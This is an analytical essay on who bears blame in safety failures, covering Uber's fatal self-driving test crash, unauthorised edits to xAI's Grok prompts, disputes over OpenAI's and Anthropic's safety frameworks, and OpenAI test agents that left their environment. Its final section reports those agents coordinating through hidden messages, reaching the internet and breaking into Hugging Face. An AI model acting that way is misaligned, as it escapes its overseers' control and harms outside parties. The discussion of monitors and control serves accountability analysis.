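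None of these management decisions seems to have broken a rule. Uber had written the two-person protocol itself and was free to change it. Federal standards did not require automatic emergency braking, so disabling it did not violate them. Arizona did not require companies to apply for permission to test. The supervisors' clearest breach was never giving Vasquez the drug tests that company policy required, even after the crash, but the NTSB found that impairment played no part. An inquiry that looked only for broken rules would therefore have faulted Vasquez for watching her phone and her supervisors for the missed drug tests, and overlooked the decision to leave her alone in the car.

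### The NTSB's separation of cause from blame

The NTSB states that it does not assign fault or blame, and federal law bars the use of its reports in civil suits for damages. Its investigators look for ways to prevent future crashes, so they can call a person's conduct a cause without deciding whether that person deserves punishment.

The National Transportation Safety Board found that the probable cause of the crash was "the failure of the vehicle operator to monitor the driving environment" because she was distracted by her phone. It found that Uber had contributed through inadequate risk assessment, ineffective oversight of operators, and a lack of measures against complacency, "all a consequence of its inadequate safety culture". The last factors it listed were that Elaine Herzberg, the pedestrian who was killed, had crossed outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and that Arizona's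 oversight of testing was weak.

The evidence doesn't support reading this order as a ranking of responsibility. An attentive operator would probably have avoided the crash, and according to Volvo's figures, the car's original brakes would probably have avoided it too. Both failures were causes in the sense that Porter and colleagues use. Vasquez's failure was the last one before the impact, which may be why it comes first in the finding.

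The explanation of her inattention makes the order look even stranger. The NTSB calls her prolonged distraction a typical effect of automation complacency, in which people monitor a machine less closely when it usually works. Studies have found it in air traffic control, aviation crashes and simulated industrial plants, and the NTSB had already linked two car crashes to drivers' overreliance on automation. The effect grows as the machine becomes more reliable, because people who rarely see a failure stop looking for one. Vasquez had made 73 trips on the same route, so she had good reason to expect another uneventful one.

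Visual Expert, a website on vision and human factors, argues that the NTSB's conclusion contradicts this analysis. That seems too strong, because a failure can be predictable and still cause a crash. But if the failure was predictable, Uber should have planned for it. Bruce Landsberg, the NTSB's vice-chairman, made a similar point in a concurring statement, calling the crash "predictable and avoidable". He saw automation complacency in Uber's management too. The tests had gone so well that the company decided it could do without the second person.

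Public coverage didn't keep cause and blame separate. When prosecutors charged Vasquez, DW's *Safety driver charged in fatal Uber crash* (2020) reported the NTSB's finding about her as the main cause of the crash, which a reader could easily have taken as a verdict.

### One conviction

Prosecutors in Maricopa County, which includes Tempe, had worked with Uber on a public safety campaign, as the law firm Jones Day (2019) explains. The prosecutors passed the case to neighbouring Yavapai County to avoid a conflict of interest. The Yavapai County Attorney, Sheila Polk, replied in a letter on 4 March 2019 that she had found "no basis for criminal liability for the Uber corporation" (Polk, 2019). She gave no reasons and didn't identify which of the separate requirements for corporate criminal liability was missing.

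Once Uber was out of the case, there was no longer a conflict of interest, so Polk returned the file to Maricopa County. She recommended an expert analysis of the crash video to establish what the person in the driver's seat should have seen, and when. In her letter, she did not discuss whether any manager or executive might be personally liable. She wrote it more than eight months before the NTSB adopted its final report, which included findings about Uber's safety culture.

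Maricopa County prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide on 27 August 2020, and she pleaded not guilty that September. The county attorney called distracted driving "an issue of great importance in our community" in a press release quoted by KTAR's *Woman indicted in Tempe self-driving Uber accident that killed pedestrian*. NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023) reported that Vasquez pleaded guilty to the lesser charge of endangerment on 28 July 2023 and that a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. The offence was an "undesignated felony", which the court could reclassify as a misdemeanour if she completed her probation.

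Uber faced consequences outside the criminal courts. It settled with Herzberg's family, and Arizona's governor suspended its testing eight days after the crash. But the prosecutors' only stated conclusion about the company was one sentence in Polk's letter. No trial tested that conclusion or the case against Vasquez.

### Whether Vasquez deserved punishment

The argument for punishing Vasquez is fairly simple, starting with the fact that she knew the rule. Uber taught it in the first week of training, and Lauren Smiley's WIRED feature, republished as True Story Award's *I'm the Operator*, describes a poster in Uber's garage showing a driver staring at a phone, with the words "It Can Wait". Obeying the rule would have meant only some boredom. The danger was also foreseeable, because she told investigators that operators routinely encountered people crossing outside crosswalks. The person at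 risk had not agreed to take part in a test.

Automation complacency is a weaker excuse for the operator starting the show than for her failing to look up from it. The car spent 39 minutes on public roads before the crash, so it left Uber's site at about 9:19, three minutes after the stream began. She had therefore set up the distraction before the drive started, rather than losing focus out of boredom along the way. Seventy-three uneventful trips may explain why this seemed safe to her, but it was still deliberate.

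Those who oppose punishing her can say that Uber gave her a task people do badly and then removed the safeguards that made failure survivable. It took away her colleague, switched off the Volvo's emergency braking, and delayed the braking of its own system without warning her. The 18 operators Uber had already caught suggest that quite a few comparable colleagues might have failed in the same way, which matters under the substitution test. Prosecuting her might also do little to prevent another crash, because fear doesn't make it easier to monitor a reliable machine for hours.

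*Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*, an article in the *Arizona State Law Journal*, asks whether it is reasonable to expect a backup driver to respond instantly. The difficulty of doing so would be a strong defence for an attentive operator with one second to react, but it helps Vasquez less because she would have had two to four seconds if she had been watching the road.

Some punishment therefore seems justified, though Uber's choices are a reason for leniency. Five weeks after Vasquez's plea, a judge in the same court sentenced another driver to four and a half years in prison for negligent homicide, according to the Arizona Department of Public Safety's *Driver Convicted of Negligent Homicide*. That driver had killed a motorcyclist while texting. Vasquez's sentence was much lighter, though the charges differed and other details of the cases may have too.

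The authorities examined Vasquez more closely than her managers, which is hard to defend. Prosecutors wanted an expert to establish what Vasquez should have seen in a few seconds at night. Uber's managers had months to consider what a lone operator might do, but no prosecutor publicly explained why their judgement did not merit a charge.

### What Uber changed

Uber resumed testing on public roads in December 2018, with two people in each car again. A new camera system sounded a chime when the driver looked away for several seconds, and sent a report to a supervisor. Uber also removed the one-second delay, and changed the software to allow for people crossing outside crosswalks and to keep an object's tracking history when its classification changed. In Uber's simulation of the crash, the revised software braked more than four seconds before the original moment of impact and avoided Herzberg.

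The Volvo's emergency braking now stayed on. Uber's engineers had changed the frequency of their radars and worked with Volvo to decide which system's braking command took priority. The incompatibility was therefore real but could be solved within nine months, which weakens any claim that Uber had no alternative. However, the company was by then testing at no more than 25 mph on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh, so the new arrangements had not yet been used at the 45 mph of the original tests.

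Uber also created a safety department independent of the development and testing teams, and hired experienced safety managers to run it. Each operator signed the phone policy. Any employee could now report a safety concern and ask for testing to stop, which is roughly what Miller had needed in March. The NTSB describes this as a right to request a suspension, so someone with more authority presumably still had to agree.

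## xAI's unauthorised changes to Grok in 2025: one employee or missing controls

In February and May 2025, xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, said that someone had changed the instructions of its chatbot, Grok, without permission. Both incidents raise the question of why the person was able to do so. Uber enforced its phone rule by occasionally watching video of its operators, but a software company can do better by having its systems automatically block changes to its product until a second person approves them.

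A system prompt is text that the company places ahead of the user's messages to tell the chatbot how to behave. Changing what a model learned in training takes more training, but a new system prompt works as soon as the company's servers start sending it, so one edited line can change the answers every user gets. The results are hard to predict. Patrick Hall, who teaches data ethics at George Washington University, told NPR (*Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'*, 2025) that language models don't precisely understand their system prompts and are still just predicting the next word.

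In its frontier safety framework, xAI (2025) lists system prompts among its safeguards against malicious use because they instruct Grok to refuse requests for help with serious crimes. Anyone who can rewrite the prompt on their own can therefore weaken this safeguard.

### Two changes in three months

In February 2025, users of X, Musk's social network, noticed a new line in Grok's system prompt telling it to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, confirmed the change and said an employee had made it, thinking it would help, "without asking anyone at the company for confirmation" (Fortune, 2025). He said the employee had come from OpenAI and hadn't "fully absorbed xAI's culture yet". xAI removed the line after users pointed it out. Babuschkin also said that Musk was not involved and that "the system is working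 as it should", according to Windows Central.

At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May, someone changed the prompt of the Grok account that replies to posts on X. Grok then repeatedly brought up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa when answering unrelated questions. In a statement reproduced by VentureBeat, xAI said that an "unauthorized modification" had directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic, and that the change had "circumvented" its existing code review process for prompts. xAI had reversed the change by the time it issued the statement the next day (Bloomberg Law, *Musk's xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for 'White Genocide' Glitches*, 2025). It did not disclose who had made the change (Neowin, *Criticism leads xAI to open source Grok system prompts*) or what had happened to the staff involved (Engadget, *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an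 'unauthorized modification'*).

The statement, which IT-Online also quoted, contained three promises:

1. xAI would publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a website for sharing code, so that the public could review every change.
2. It would add checks so that employees "can't modify the prompt without review".
3. It would set up a team to monitor Grok's answers around the clock.

### What the employees did

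According to Babuschkin, the February employee meant well but did not ask for approval. This was a violation only if xAI had a rule requiring approval and had taught it to new staff, and his published remarks leave that open. If there was no such rule, the employee showed poor judgement but did not break a safety procedure. Babuschkin's comment about culture is also a weak defence of xAI, because every company hires people who have yet to absorb its culture, which is a good reason to have someone else check their changes. The substitution test also favours the employee, since another newcomer with the same access could easily have made a similar mistake.

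The person behind the May change has less of an excuse because, by xAI's account, there was a review process and this person bypassed it. But bypassing it could mean very different things. If the engineer forged an approval, they deceived colleagues and deserve most of the criticism that the word "rogue" implies. If the software accepted changes without review, the engineer broke a rule but did not have to defeat any control. xAI has not said which is closer to what happened.

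The person's seniority also matters. The February instruction protected Musk from criticism, and the May one concerned the country where he grew up, so people wondered whether someone senior had wanted the changes. No public evidence shows that anyone senior did, and Babuschkin denied it for February. But without knowing the person's position, outsiders can't tell whether an employee deceived management or managers bypassed their own process.

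### What a second approver would have stopped

The relevant control is two-person approval, in which the software blocks every change to the prompt, whoever makes it, until someone else approves it. If the company needs an emergency override, using it immediately alerts other people. Unlike a written rule that engineers should seek review, this control stops the change when an engineer forgets or ignores that step.

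Review by a colleague would very probably have stopped the February change. Musk advertises Grok as "maximally truth-seeking", and the reviewer would have seen a single line telling it to ignore sources critical of him. Most colleagues would have asked about that line. The May instruction should also have stood out, unless the reviewer agreed with it.

Two-person approval can fail if reviewers approve each other's work without reading it, or if both people agree to break a rule. It also slows urgent repairs. But reading a few lines of text takes minutes, which is far less staff time than Uber needed for the second person it removed from each of its cars.

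An individual engineer can't impose this control on everyone else. That was the job of whoever ran xAI's engineering, and of the executives above them who decided how freely staff could change a live product. xAI has not publicly named anyone who was responsible for the control. Its later framework assigns identified risks to "risk owners" but doesn't name them.

### Whether the "rogue employee" explanation holds

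xAI has a reasonable defence for May. Someone has to be able to repair Grok at three in the morning, and a person with that access can misuse it. Even organisations with strict controls sometimes suffer from determined insiders. xAI had a review process, reversed the change by the next day, admitted publicly that its process had failed, and promised to strengthen it. If the engineer went to great lengths to evade a sound control, xAI's leaders may have little to answer for beyond having hired the wrong person.

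The strength of this defence depends on how hard the review was to evade. xAI could have disclosed, without helping attackers, whether one account could release a prompt change alone. It promised checks so that employees "can't" skip review, which suggests that at least some of them could before. The defence doesn't apply to the February change because, on Babuschkin's account, nobody evaded any controls.

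The February incident also affects how to judge xAI's leaders over the one in May. xAI called its review process "existing" but did not say when it began. If the process was already in place in February, a new employee had ignored it, yet Babuschkin described the system as working. If xAI introduced it afterwards, management did respond to the first incident, but someone bypassed the new process in less than three months. The second possibility reflects better on xAI. In either case, its leaders had recently seen an employee change the prompt alone, so they could not claim the ignorance of the risk that Thompson's test would require to excuse executives.

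The second unauthorised change, in May, is also evidence that xAI's controls were poor. Suppose that in any three months, an unauthorised prompt change has a 5 per cent chance of reaching users at a company with good controls and a 40 per cent chance at one with poor controls. Someone who thought after February that xAI's controls were equally likely to be good or poor should, after May, think it about 89 per cent likely that they were poor. These figures are invented, and comparing xAI with its rivals would not provide better ones, because most rivals don't publish their system prompts. Of the nine companies in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), only Anthropic and xAI do, so a line like the one added to Grok's prompt in February could have gone unnoticed elsewhere.

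Babuschkin had a point when he praised the openness of the prompts, since users found the February instruction because they could read it. But users can catch a bad change this way only after it has gone live, and only if they can see the text Grok is actually using. The "rogue employee" explanation fails for February and is at best incomplete for May.

### The failure in July

Grok failed again in July, and this time xAI did not claim that an employee had acted alone. On 4 July Musk announced that Grok had improved "significantly". That weekend xAI updated its public instructions, telling Grok to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect", as Czopek reported in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (2025). On 8 July Grok posted antisemitic replies, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler".

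xAI said an update had introduced "deprecated code" that made Grok susceptible to extremist posts on X, Engadget reported in *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*. The update went live at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July, according to Maginative, and xAI said it was active for 16 hours. KEYT listed the instructions that xAI blamed, including one telling Grok that it was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". xAI removed the code and said it had rebuilt the system to prevent further abuse.

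Two-person approval might not have helped here. If the update was ordinary and staff believed it was harmless, a second reviewer could have believed the same. Catching this kind of failure requires testing how Grok behaves after a change, regardless of who approved it.

The faulty instructions may not have been the whole cause either. Musk wrote on 12 July that he had spent several hours trying to solve the problem with the system prompt, but that there was "too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level", meaning in the underlying model. The software developer Ian Bicking, quoted that month on the programmer Simon Willison's blog, had made a similar argument. He thought that a change of prompt could not push other companies' models into racism and Nazism, and that Grok's susceptibility therefore suggested a looser approach to safety. If they are right, earlier decisions about training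 and testing had left Grok in a state where a few lines in a prompt could cause this behaviour, and those decisions are harder to attribute to a single engineer.

Musk's post also suggests that he was working on the prompt himself. A rule against changing it without review would achieve little if it didn't apply to the head of the company.

### Whether xAI kept its promises

xAI started publishing its prompts in May, and in mid-July it posted its corrections to Grok 4's prompts on GitHub. But Willison found that the instruction about offending people who are politically correct, which xAI blamed for the July failure, did not appear anywhere in the published history. He pointed out that xAI was updating the collection by hand, and recommended that it publish each new prompt automatically. Members of the public who took up xAI's invitation to review every change had therefore been reading an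 incomplete record.

xAI no longer seems to release its prompts regularly, although the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025) credited it with doing so in November 2025. By September 2026, xAI's GitHub page listed the last prompt update as 18 November 2025, even though the company had updated several other projects that September. (The Future of Life Institute dates the last prompt update to December.) Either xAI has barely changed Grok's prompts for most of a year, which would be surprising after the changes of 2025, or it has stopped publishing them.

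The promise of mandatory review is harder to verify. In a July 2025 letter on a U.S. Senate website, members of Congress asked xAI what checks it had put in place after May. The framework that xAI published that December has no rule on who must approve a change to a system prompt, though it would have been an obvious place to describe such checks.

The faulty July code ran for 16 hours, which suggests that the round-the-clock monitoring xAI had promised less than two months earlier wasn't working well. It doesn't prove that there was no monitoring team, since the worst posts may have come late in that period and the team may have lacked the authority to switch Grok off. The December framework makes risk owners responsible for monitoring, including of public comments on X.

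The framework goes further than xAI's earlier explanations in one respect. After resolving an imminent threat of serious harm, xAI "may" hold a post-mortem on whether changes to "systemic factors (for example, safety culture)" could have prevented it. Such a review would have been useful in February. But it is optional, and a politically slanted prompt would probably not count as an imminent threat of serious harm.

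### Safety staffing in 2026

In March 2026, X investigated racist and offensive posts by Grok, according to the OECD's *X Investigates Grok Chatbot for Generating Racist and Offensive Posts* (2026). Grok had produced the posts in response to users' requests, so they are evidence about its safeguards but not of another unauthorised change.

Jimmy Ba, an xAI co-founder who led research and safety, announced his departure in February 2026, and Fortune (2026) counted six of the twelve founders gone. Musk said some departures were part of a restructuring to "improve speed of execution". These facts don't show that safety work had stopped or that anyone left because of it.

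Former employees made much stronger allegations anonymously to The Verge. One said that there was "zero safety whatsoever in the company" and that Musk regarded safety measures as censorship, according to The Decoder's *xAI's founder exodus reportedly tied to safety concerns*. According to *What's behind the mass exodus at xAI?*, a source who had left earlier that year said that xAI had let its safety team go and had little or no safety review left for its models. Bloomberg's *Former xAI Staffer Says He Was Fired for Questioning Grok Safety* (2026) reports that another former employee, Devin Kim, alleges in a lawsuit that xAI fired him for raising concerns about Grok's safety. People who have left a company on bad terms may exaggerate, and anonymous quotations and a court complaint cannot prove the allegations. But the claim about the safety team is specific enough that xAI could rebut it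 by saying who works on safety and what they can block.

The Future of Life Institute's reviewers gave xAI an F for governance and accountability in July 2026, and the report found "no evidence of a meaningful safety team". This fits the former employees' account, but it is weaker support than it looks because xAI did not return the institute's survey that year and the reviewers relied largely on what the company had made public.

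## Safety commitments bypassed or rewritten by leaders at OpenAI and Anthropic

Leaders can often change a safety rule instead of breaking it, as Uber's leaders did when they removed the second operator from each test car. They can also decide what a rule means. This makes their breaches harder to identify, because an accused executive can often reply that the rule meant something else or no longer applies.

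### Two earlier disputes at OpenAI

Microsoft and OpenAI set up a joint Deployment Safety Board in 2021 to review powerful models before release, as Microsoft's *2023 UK AI Safety Summit Response* (2023) explains. The New Yorker reported in April 2026 that Microsoft had tested GPT-4 in 2022 on users of its Bing search engine in India. According to Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims*, Microsoft went ahead without the board's clearance and against OpenAI's advice. Windows Central's *Sam Altman’s ouster as OpenAI CEO was reportedly a cocktail of deception* suggests that Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, knew of the test but did not tell its directors.

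If this account is right, the breach was mainly Microsoft's. Microsoft had both the model and the search engine, so in practice it could start the test without anyone's approval. The complaint about Altman is that he didn't tell OpenAI's directors about the decision, so they couldn't question it.

The other dispute concerned GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024. Three anonymous employees told the Washington Post that the company had rushed safety tests to meet its launch date. One said OpenAI had planned the launch party "prior to knowing if it was safe to launch", as Ayag reported for Rappler. Lindsey Held, a spokesperson, replied that OpenAI "didn't cut corners", though she acknowledged the stress on staff. An OpenAI representative also said the preparedness team had the full support of top executives, according to the Sun Journal.

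Both sides could be telling the truth, because a team can run every required test but rush them. Even OpenAI's later frontier safety framework, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), sets no minimum time for the tests it requires before release. Leaders who squeeze testing into the last days before a launch may therefore break no rule. A published minimum time would at least give outsiders something to check.

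### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

On 5 February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software. Altman called it "our first model that hits 'high' for cybersecurity" (Fortune, 2026), but OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the safety report published with the model, reported no definitive evidence that it reached the High threshold. OpenAI treated the model as High because it could not rule this out.

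Within days, The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released the model without safeguards that its own framework required. If true, this would also violate California's SB 53, which obliges large developers to follow the frameworks they publish. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports the complaint and OpenAI's reply that it was "confident" it had complied.

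The missing safeguards were against misalignment, in which a model acts against its developer's intentions. They cover OpenAI's internal use of the model, where it could in principle sabotage research or evade monitoring. The dispute is over whether the requirement for these safeguards depends on the model having "long-range autonomy", which OpenAI defines as the ability to carry out, without human direction, a series of actions long enough for something like a cyberattack. A table in the framework describes the risk from High cybersecurity capability in one column and lists the safeguards in the next.

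| Column | Wording | If The Midas Project is right | If OpenAI is right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Risk | "In conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability", a model that can bypass technical safeguards could undermine OpenAI's control of all other risks | This explains one danger of High capability | This sets a condition for the safeguards |
| Safeguards | "Require safeguards meeting High standard against misalignment" for large-scale internal deployment | Every High model needs them | Only a High model with long-range autonomy needs them |

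In the system card, OpenAI wrote that it had "recently realized" this wording was ambiguous. It said it meant that the safeguards are necessary only when High cyber capability and long-range autonomy occur together, and it promised to clarify this in future versions. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, replied that the documents didn't look ambiguous to him.

OpenAI's reading does fit the purpose of the rule. If the danger comes from combining two abilities, a model with only one of them doesn't pose that danger. But the wording favours the complaint. The safeguards column already includes conditions, such as "for large-scale internal deployment", so OpenAI could easily have put autonomy there too. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an April 2025 post on the forum LessWrong, interpreted the rule much as The Midas Project later did, though its summary ended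 with the qualifier "probably".

An appendix to the framework also makes OpenAI's reading harder to accept. In it, OpenAI lists several ways to show that it has dealt with the risk of misalignment, including using tests of long-range autonomy to show that the model can't act autonomously. That option would make little sense if only models with long-range autonomy needed these safeguards. OpenAI calls the list illustrative, so this isn't conclusive.

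The appendix also clarifies how the disputed condition affects OpenAI's obligations. Even on The Midas Project's reading, OpenAI could have complied by demonstrating that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked autonomy. It would have had to present the evidence in a safeguards report for assessment by its Safety Advisory Group, an internal panel of OpenAI leaders. On OpenAI's reading, it owes no such report if it judges that the model lacks autonomy. The two sides therefore disagree mainly about whether OpenAI must submit evidence for that judgement.

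That mattered because OpenAI admitted that it had no robust tests of long-range autonomy and was relying on proxies. It also admitted that its monitoring of internal use, which reviewed the model's actions only afterwards, would not be adequate for a safeguards report on internal deployment. OpenAI assumed that the model had High cyber capability because it couldn't rule it out, yet it assumed that the model lacked long-range autonomy, which it couldn't measure well.

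The evidence on autonomy was mixed. Irregular, an outside security firm, tested GPT-5.3-Codex on multi-stage cyberattacks, and the model solved none of the challenges. But it passed 12 of OpenAI's 15 simulated network attacks, while its predecessor passed 8, and OpenAI wrote that its performance suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy". Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, warned that the model's skill at sabotage might reduce confidence in safety arguments that rely mainly on a model being unable to cause harm. None of this proves that the model met OpenAI's demanding definition. A spokesperson told Nolan that internal experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, had confirmed that it did not.

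OpenAI probably broke the rule as written. If its leaders sincerely believed in the narrower meaning, this was a mistake rather than a violation, and nobody has shown that it caused harm. But the drafters' intent shouldn't settle the question, because outsiders could rely only on the published text. Courts in contract cases often interpret an ambiguous clause against the party that drafted it, partly because that party could have been clearer. OpenAI could have published its clarification before the release, as The Midas Project argued, and critics could then have debated whether the narrower rule was good enough.

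The California Attorney General's office told Nolan that it could not confirm or deny any investigation. A week later, the attorney general, Rob Bonta, said he was building an AI accountability programme, according to Reuters' *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation* (2026). His office has since opened an investigation into OpenAI, but it concerns OpenAI's agents hacking Hugging Face that July, according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), which cites Politico. No regulator appears to have announced a finding on the February complaint.

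OpenAI has since changed its safeguards. For its later model Astra, OpenAI said that it monitors all agentic uses for misalignment, including during training and evaluation, and that its monitors trigger a security response to interrupt high-risk activity. This is much closer to what The Midas Project said the framework already required, though it doesn't show that GPT-5.3-Codex needed the same protection.

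### Anthropic's withdrawn pledge to pause

On 24 February 2026, less than three weeks after the release of GPT-5.3-Codex, Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy. In earlier versions, it had committed "not to train or deploy models unless we have implemented adequate safeguards", according to the changelog in the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the old policy specified the safety and security measures required at each capability level and included a commitment to pause.

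The new policy keeps a duty to delay in two situations, both involving a "highly capable" model, which for now means a model that could compress two years of AI progress into one year. If Anthropic has such a model and clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If all competitors with such models can make strong safety arguments, Anthropic will delay until it at least matches them. Neither situation covers what may be the most likely one, in which Anthropic has a close competitor that takes fewer precautions.

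Anthropic has replaced the general pledge with a promise to publish a "roadmap" of safety goals and, every three to six months, a report on the risks of its models. It describes the goals as public targets, not hard commitments.

Anthropic's main reason for dropping its promise to pause dangerous AI development is a collective action problem. It argues that if one careful developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, telling Time that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Firstpost reported that Anthropic also said governments had come to prioritise competitiveness and growth, and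 that safety had gained little traction at the federal level.

This argument is strongest if a pause would change little except which company is in front. It is weaker if Anthropic's pledge made it easier for others to promise the same, or for legislators to demand it. TheZvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, asks why anyone else should make a commitment that Anthropic can't. Anthropic already had competitors when it published the first version of the policy in 2023, so it could have foreseen the basic problem, even if not the speed of the race.

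Critics also object that Anthropic broke a promise. TheZvi reports that many outsiders who follow the company closely see it this way, and that some now regard safety commitments by AI developers as worthless. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a LessWrong post defending the rewrite, concedes that people could easily have thought Anthropic was "binding ourselves to the mast", and that Anthropic was responsible for that impression. One commenter replied that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy did bind the company in this way.

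Openly changing a rule does not breach it. Anthropic published its reasons for withdrawing its pledge to pause and said that the situation it feared "has not yet arisen", so it does not seem to have dropped the pledge to excuse a release that the pledge already forbade. But a company can follow its amendment procedure and still let down people who relied on what it told them. A pledge to pause is valuable mainly because it is supposed to hold when pausing is expensive, and Anthropic withdrew its pledge because pausing might become expensive. Anthropic was more candid than OpenAI about what it was doing, but it gave up a much more important commitment.

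OpenAI had already narrowed its framework in April 2025, when it stopped assessing models before release for the risk that they could persuade or manipulate people on a large scale (Goldman and Kahn, 2025, *OpenAI updated its safety framework*). OpenAI said it would instead handle this risk through its usage rules and investigations of misuse.

### Who can overrule the people who own the rule

Both companies publish who holds which powers over their frameworks.

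| Power | OpenAI | Anthropic |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Deciding on a release | The chief executive or someone the chief executive designates, advised by the Safety Advisory Group | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy |
| Interpreting the rules | The Safety Advisory Group decides whether the framework covers a model in unclear cases | The Responsible Scaling Officer |
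| Amending the rules | The same process as for a release | The board, in consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, after the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose a change |
| Checking leaders' decisions | The board may reverse them | The board and the trust must approve a risk report if comparisons with competitors play a major role in a decision to go ahead |

The Long-Term Benefit Trust is a body of trustees with the power to choose some of Anthropic's directors.

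OpenAI's chief executive faces fewer constraints than Anthropic's. OpenAI's leadership appoints the members of the Safety Advisory Group for one-year terms, chooses its chair, and can make decisions without its participation. OpenAI cites the group's agreement about GPT-5.3-Codex, but the members' seats depend on the leaders whose decision they were assessing. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than an outsider's would be, though they may well have been right.

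At Anthropic, the chief executive can't amend the policy without the board. The board also hears every quarter about reports of possible noncompliance, and about once a year Anthropic commits to commission an outside review of whether it followed its main procedures. Anthropic promises that staff can take a report about the Responsible Scaling Officer to a board member, but it makes no such promise for reports about the chief executive, who may be the person staff find hardest to accuse.

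A board must know what leaders did to hold them accountable, but the account of the India test suggests that directors can't rely on executives to tell them. Staff are the other obvious source of this information. OpenAI lets any employee report a suspected violation of the framework or ask for a summary of test results, and California's *SB 53* forbids retaliation against certain employees who take safety concerns to the attorney general.

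A regulator is harder for leaders to overrule, but a law that makes companies follow their own frameworks still lets them decide what those frameworks say. Tyler Johnston, the founder of The Midas Project, said the law requires at minimum that a company adopt a voluntary plan of its choice and be honest about it. This gives companies a reason to promise less, since a vague commitment is harder to break. Anthropic describes its Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary and addresses some of the law's requirements in separate documents, so breaking the policy would not necessarily break the law.

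An agreement with an outsider avoids part of this problem, because the company can't rewrite it alone. When OpenAI restructured in 2025, it signed a binding agreement with Bonta that requires an internal committee to review each model's safety and security, according to Shopifreaks. OpenAI's leaders would presumably need his consent to drop that committee, whereas they can drop a passage of the framework themselves unless their board objects.

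### When an exception is legitimate

Some exceptions to safety rules are sensible. Suppose criminals are using a newly discovered software flaw to attack hospitals, and an AI company has a model that could help the hospitals find and repair it. The company's framework requires two more days of tests before release. Giving the model to a few hospital security teams immediately might be safer overall than waiting.

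Leaders could make this exception without weakening the rule if they met four conditions:

- The framework authorises it in advance by naming who may grant an exception and on what grounds. For an exception that the chief executive wants, this should be someone who can refuse, such as the board.
- Someone records it when it is granted, including which test is missing, who receives the model and when the exception ends.
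- The record contains reasons that a sceptic could examine, such as why the hospitals can't wait and what will limit the damage if the model misbehaves.
- The company discloses it to the people the rule protects. Details that would help attackers can wait, but the board, and any regulator entitled to them, should get them immediately.

Someone can also use the record to count exceptions. One may be a response to an emergency, but five in a year would suggest that the company is no longer following the rule.

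OpenAI's framework already contains something close to this. If a competitor releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own, but only if this doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, it publicly announces the change, and its safeguards remain more protective than the competitor's. The main weakness is that OpenAI's leaders decide whether they have met these conditions.

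The release of GPT-5.3-Codex did not meet all four. OpenAI disclosed its reasoning on the day of the release, which is more than most companies accused of a breach have done. But it said the rule had never required the missing safeguards, so nobody had to authorise leaving them out or set a date for adding them. OpenAI could have acknowledged that the wording required them, explained why it considered the risk low, and asked the board to approve internal use for a fixed period while it improved its monitoring. It could still have released the model on the same day, and the rule would have continued to apply to the next one.

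## Warnings before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability left their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. More than six weeks earlier, OpenAI staff had seen agents reach the internet without permission. OpenAI may not have had a rule that required anyone to stop, whereas the argument over GPT-5.3-Codex was about what a written rule meant.

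The fullest account of the warnings is the *OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, which OpenAI published that August. OpenAI names no employees in it and gives hardly any reasons for their decisions. (METR and Redwood Research, two outside groups, studied the agents' behaviour separately.)

### What staff knew at the time

OpenAI reconstructed much of its timeline afterwards. For example, its investigators worked out that agents had begun leaving each other messages in a shared software service on 12 May, but OpenAI does not indicate that anyone noticed that day. People can't be at fault for ignoring a warning they never received, so this table covers only what they knew at the time.

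| Date | What people knew | Who knew | What they did |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| About 26 May | An agent was using the messages, and agents had reached the internet against the rules | One internal team | Nothing that OpenAI has reported |
| 27 June | Agents in a hacking test were exchanging messages and using the shared service to reach other parts of the network | On-call responders | Advised that the test need not stop |
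| 5 July | The service had failed the night before, and an intruder had administrator-level control of it | Incident responders | Took the service offline and fixed the flaws they had found |
| 7 July | A rebuilt service was running | OpenAI doesn't say who decided | Resumed hacking tests |
| 17 July | Hugging Face had announced an attack the day before | OpenAI doesn't say who | Asked Hugging Face whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data |
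| 19–20 July | A new alert led to credentials stolen from Hugging Face | Responders, then executives | Stopped the tests and told Hugging Face |

The break-in at Hugging Face lasted from 11 to 13 July. The first team had seen a warning sign 46 days before it began, the on-call staff gave their advice 14 days before, and OpenAI restarted the tests four days before.

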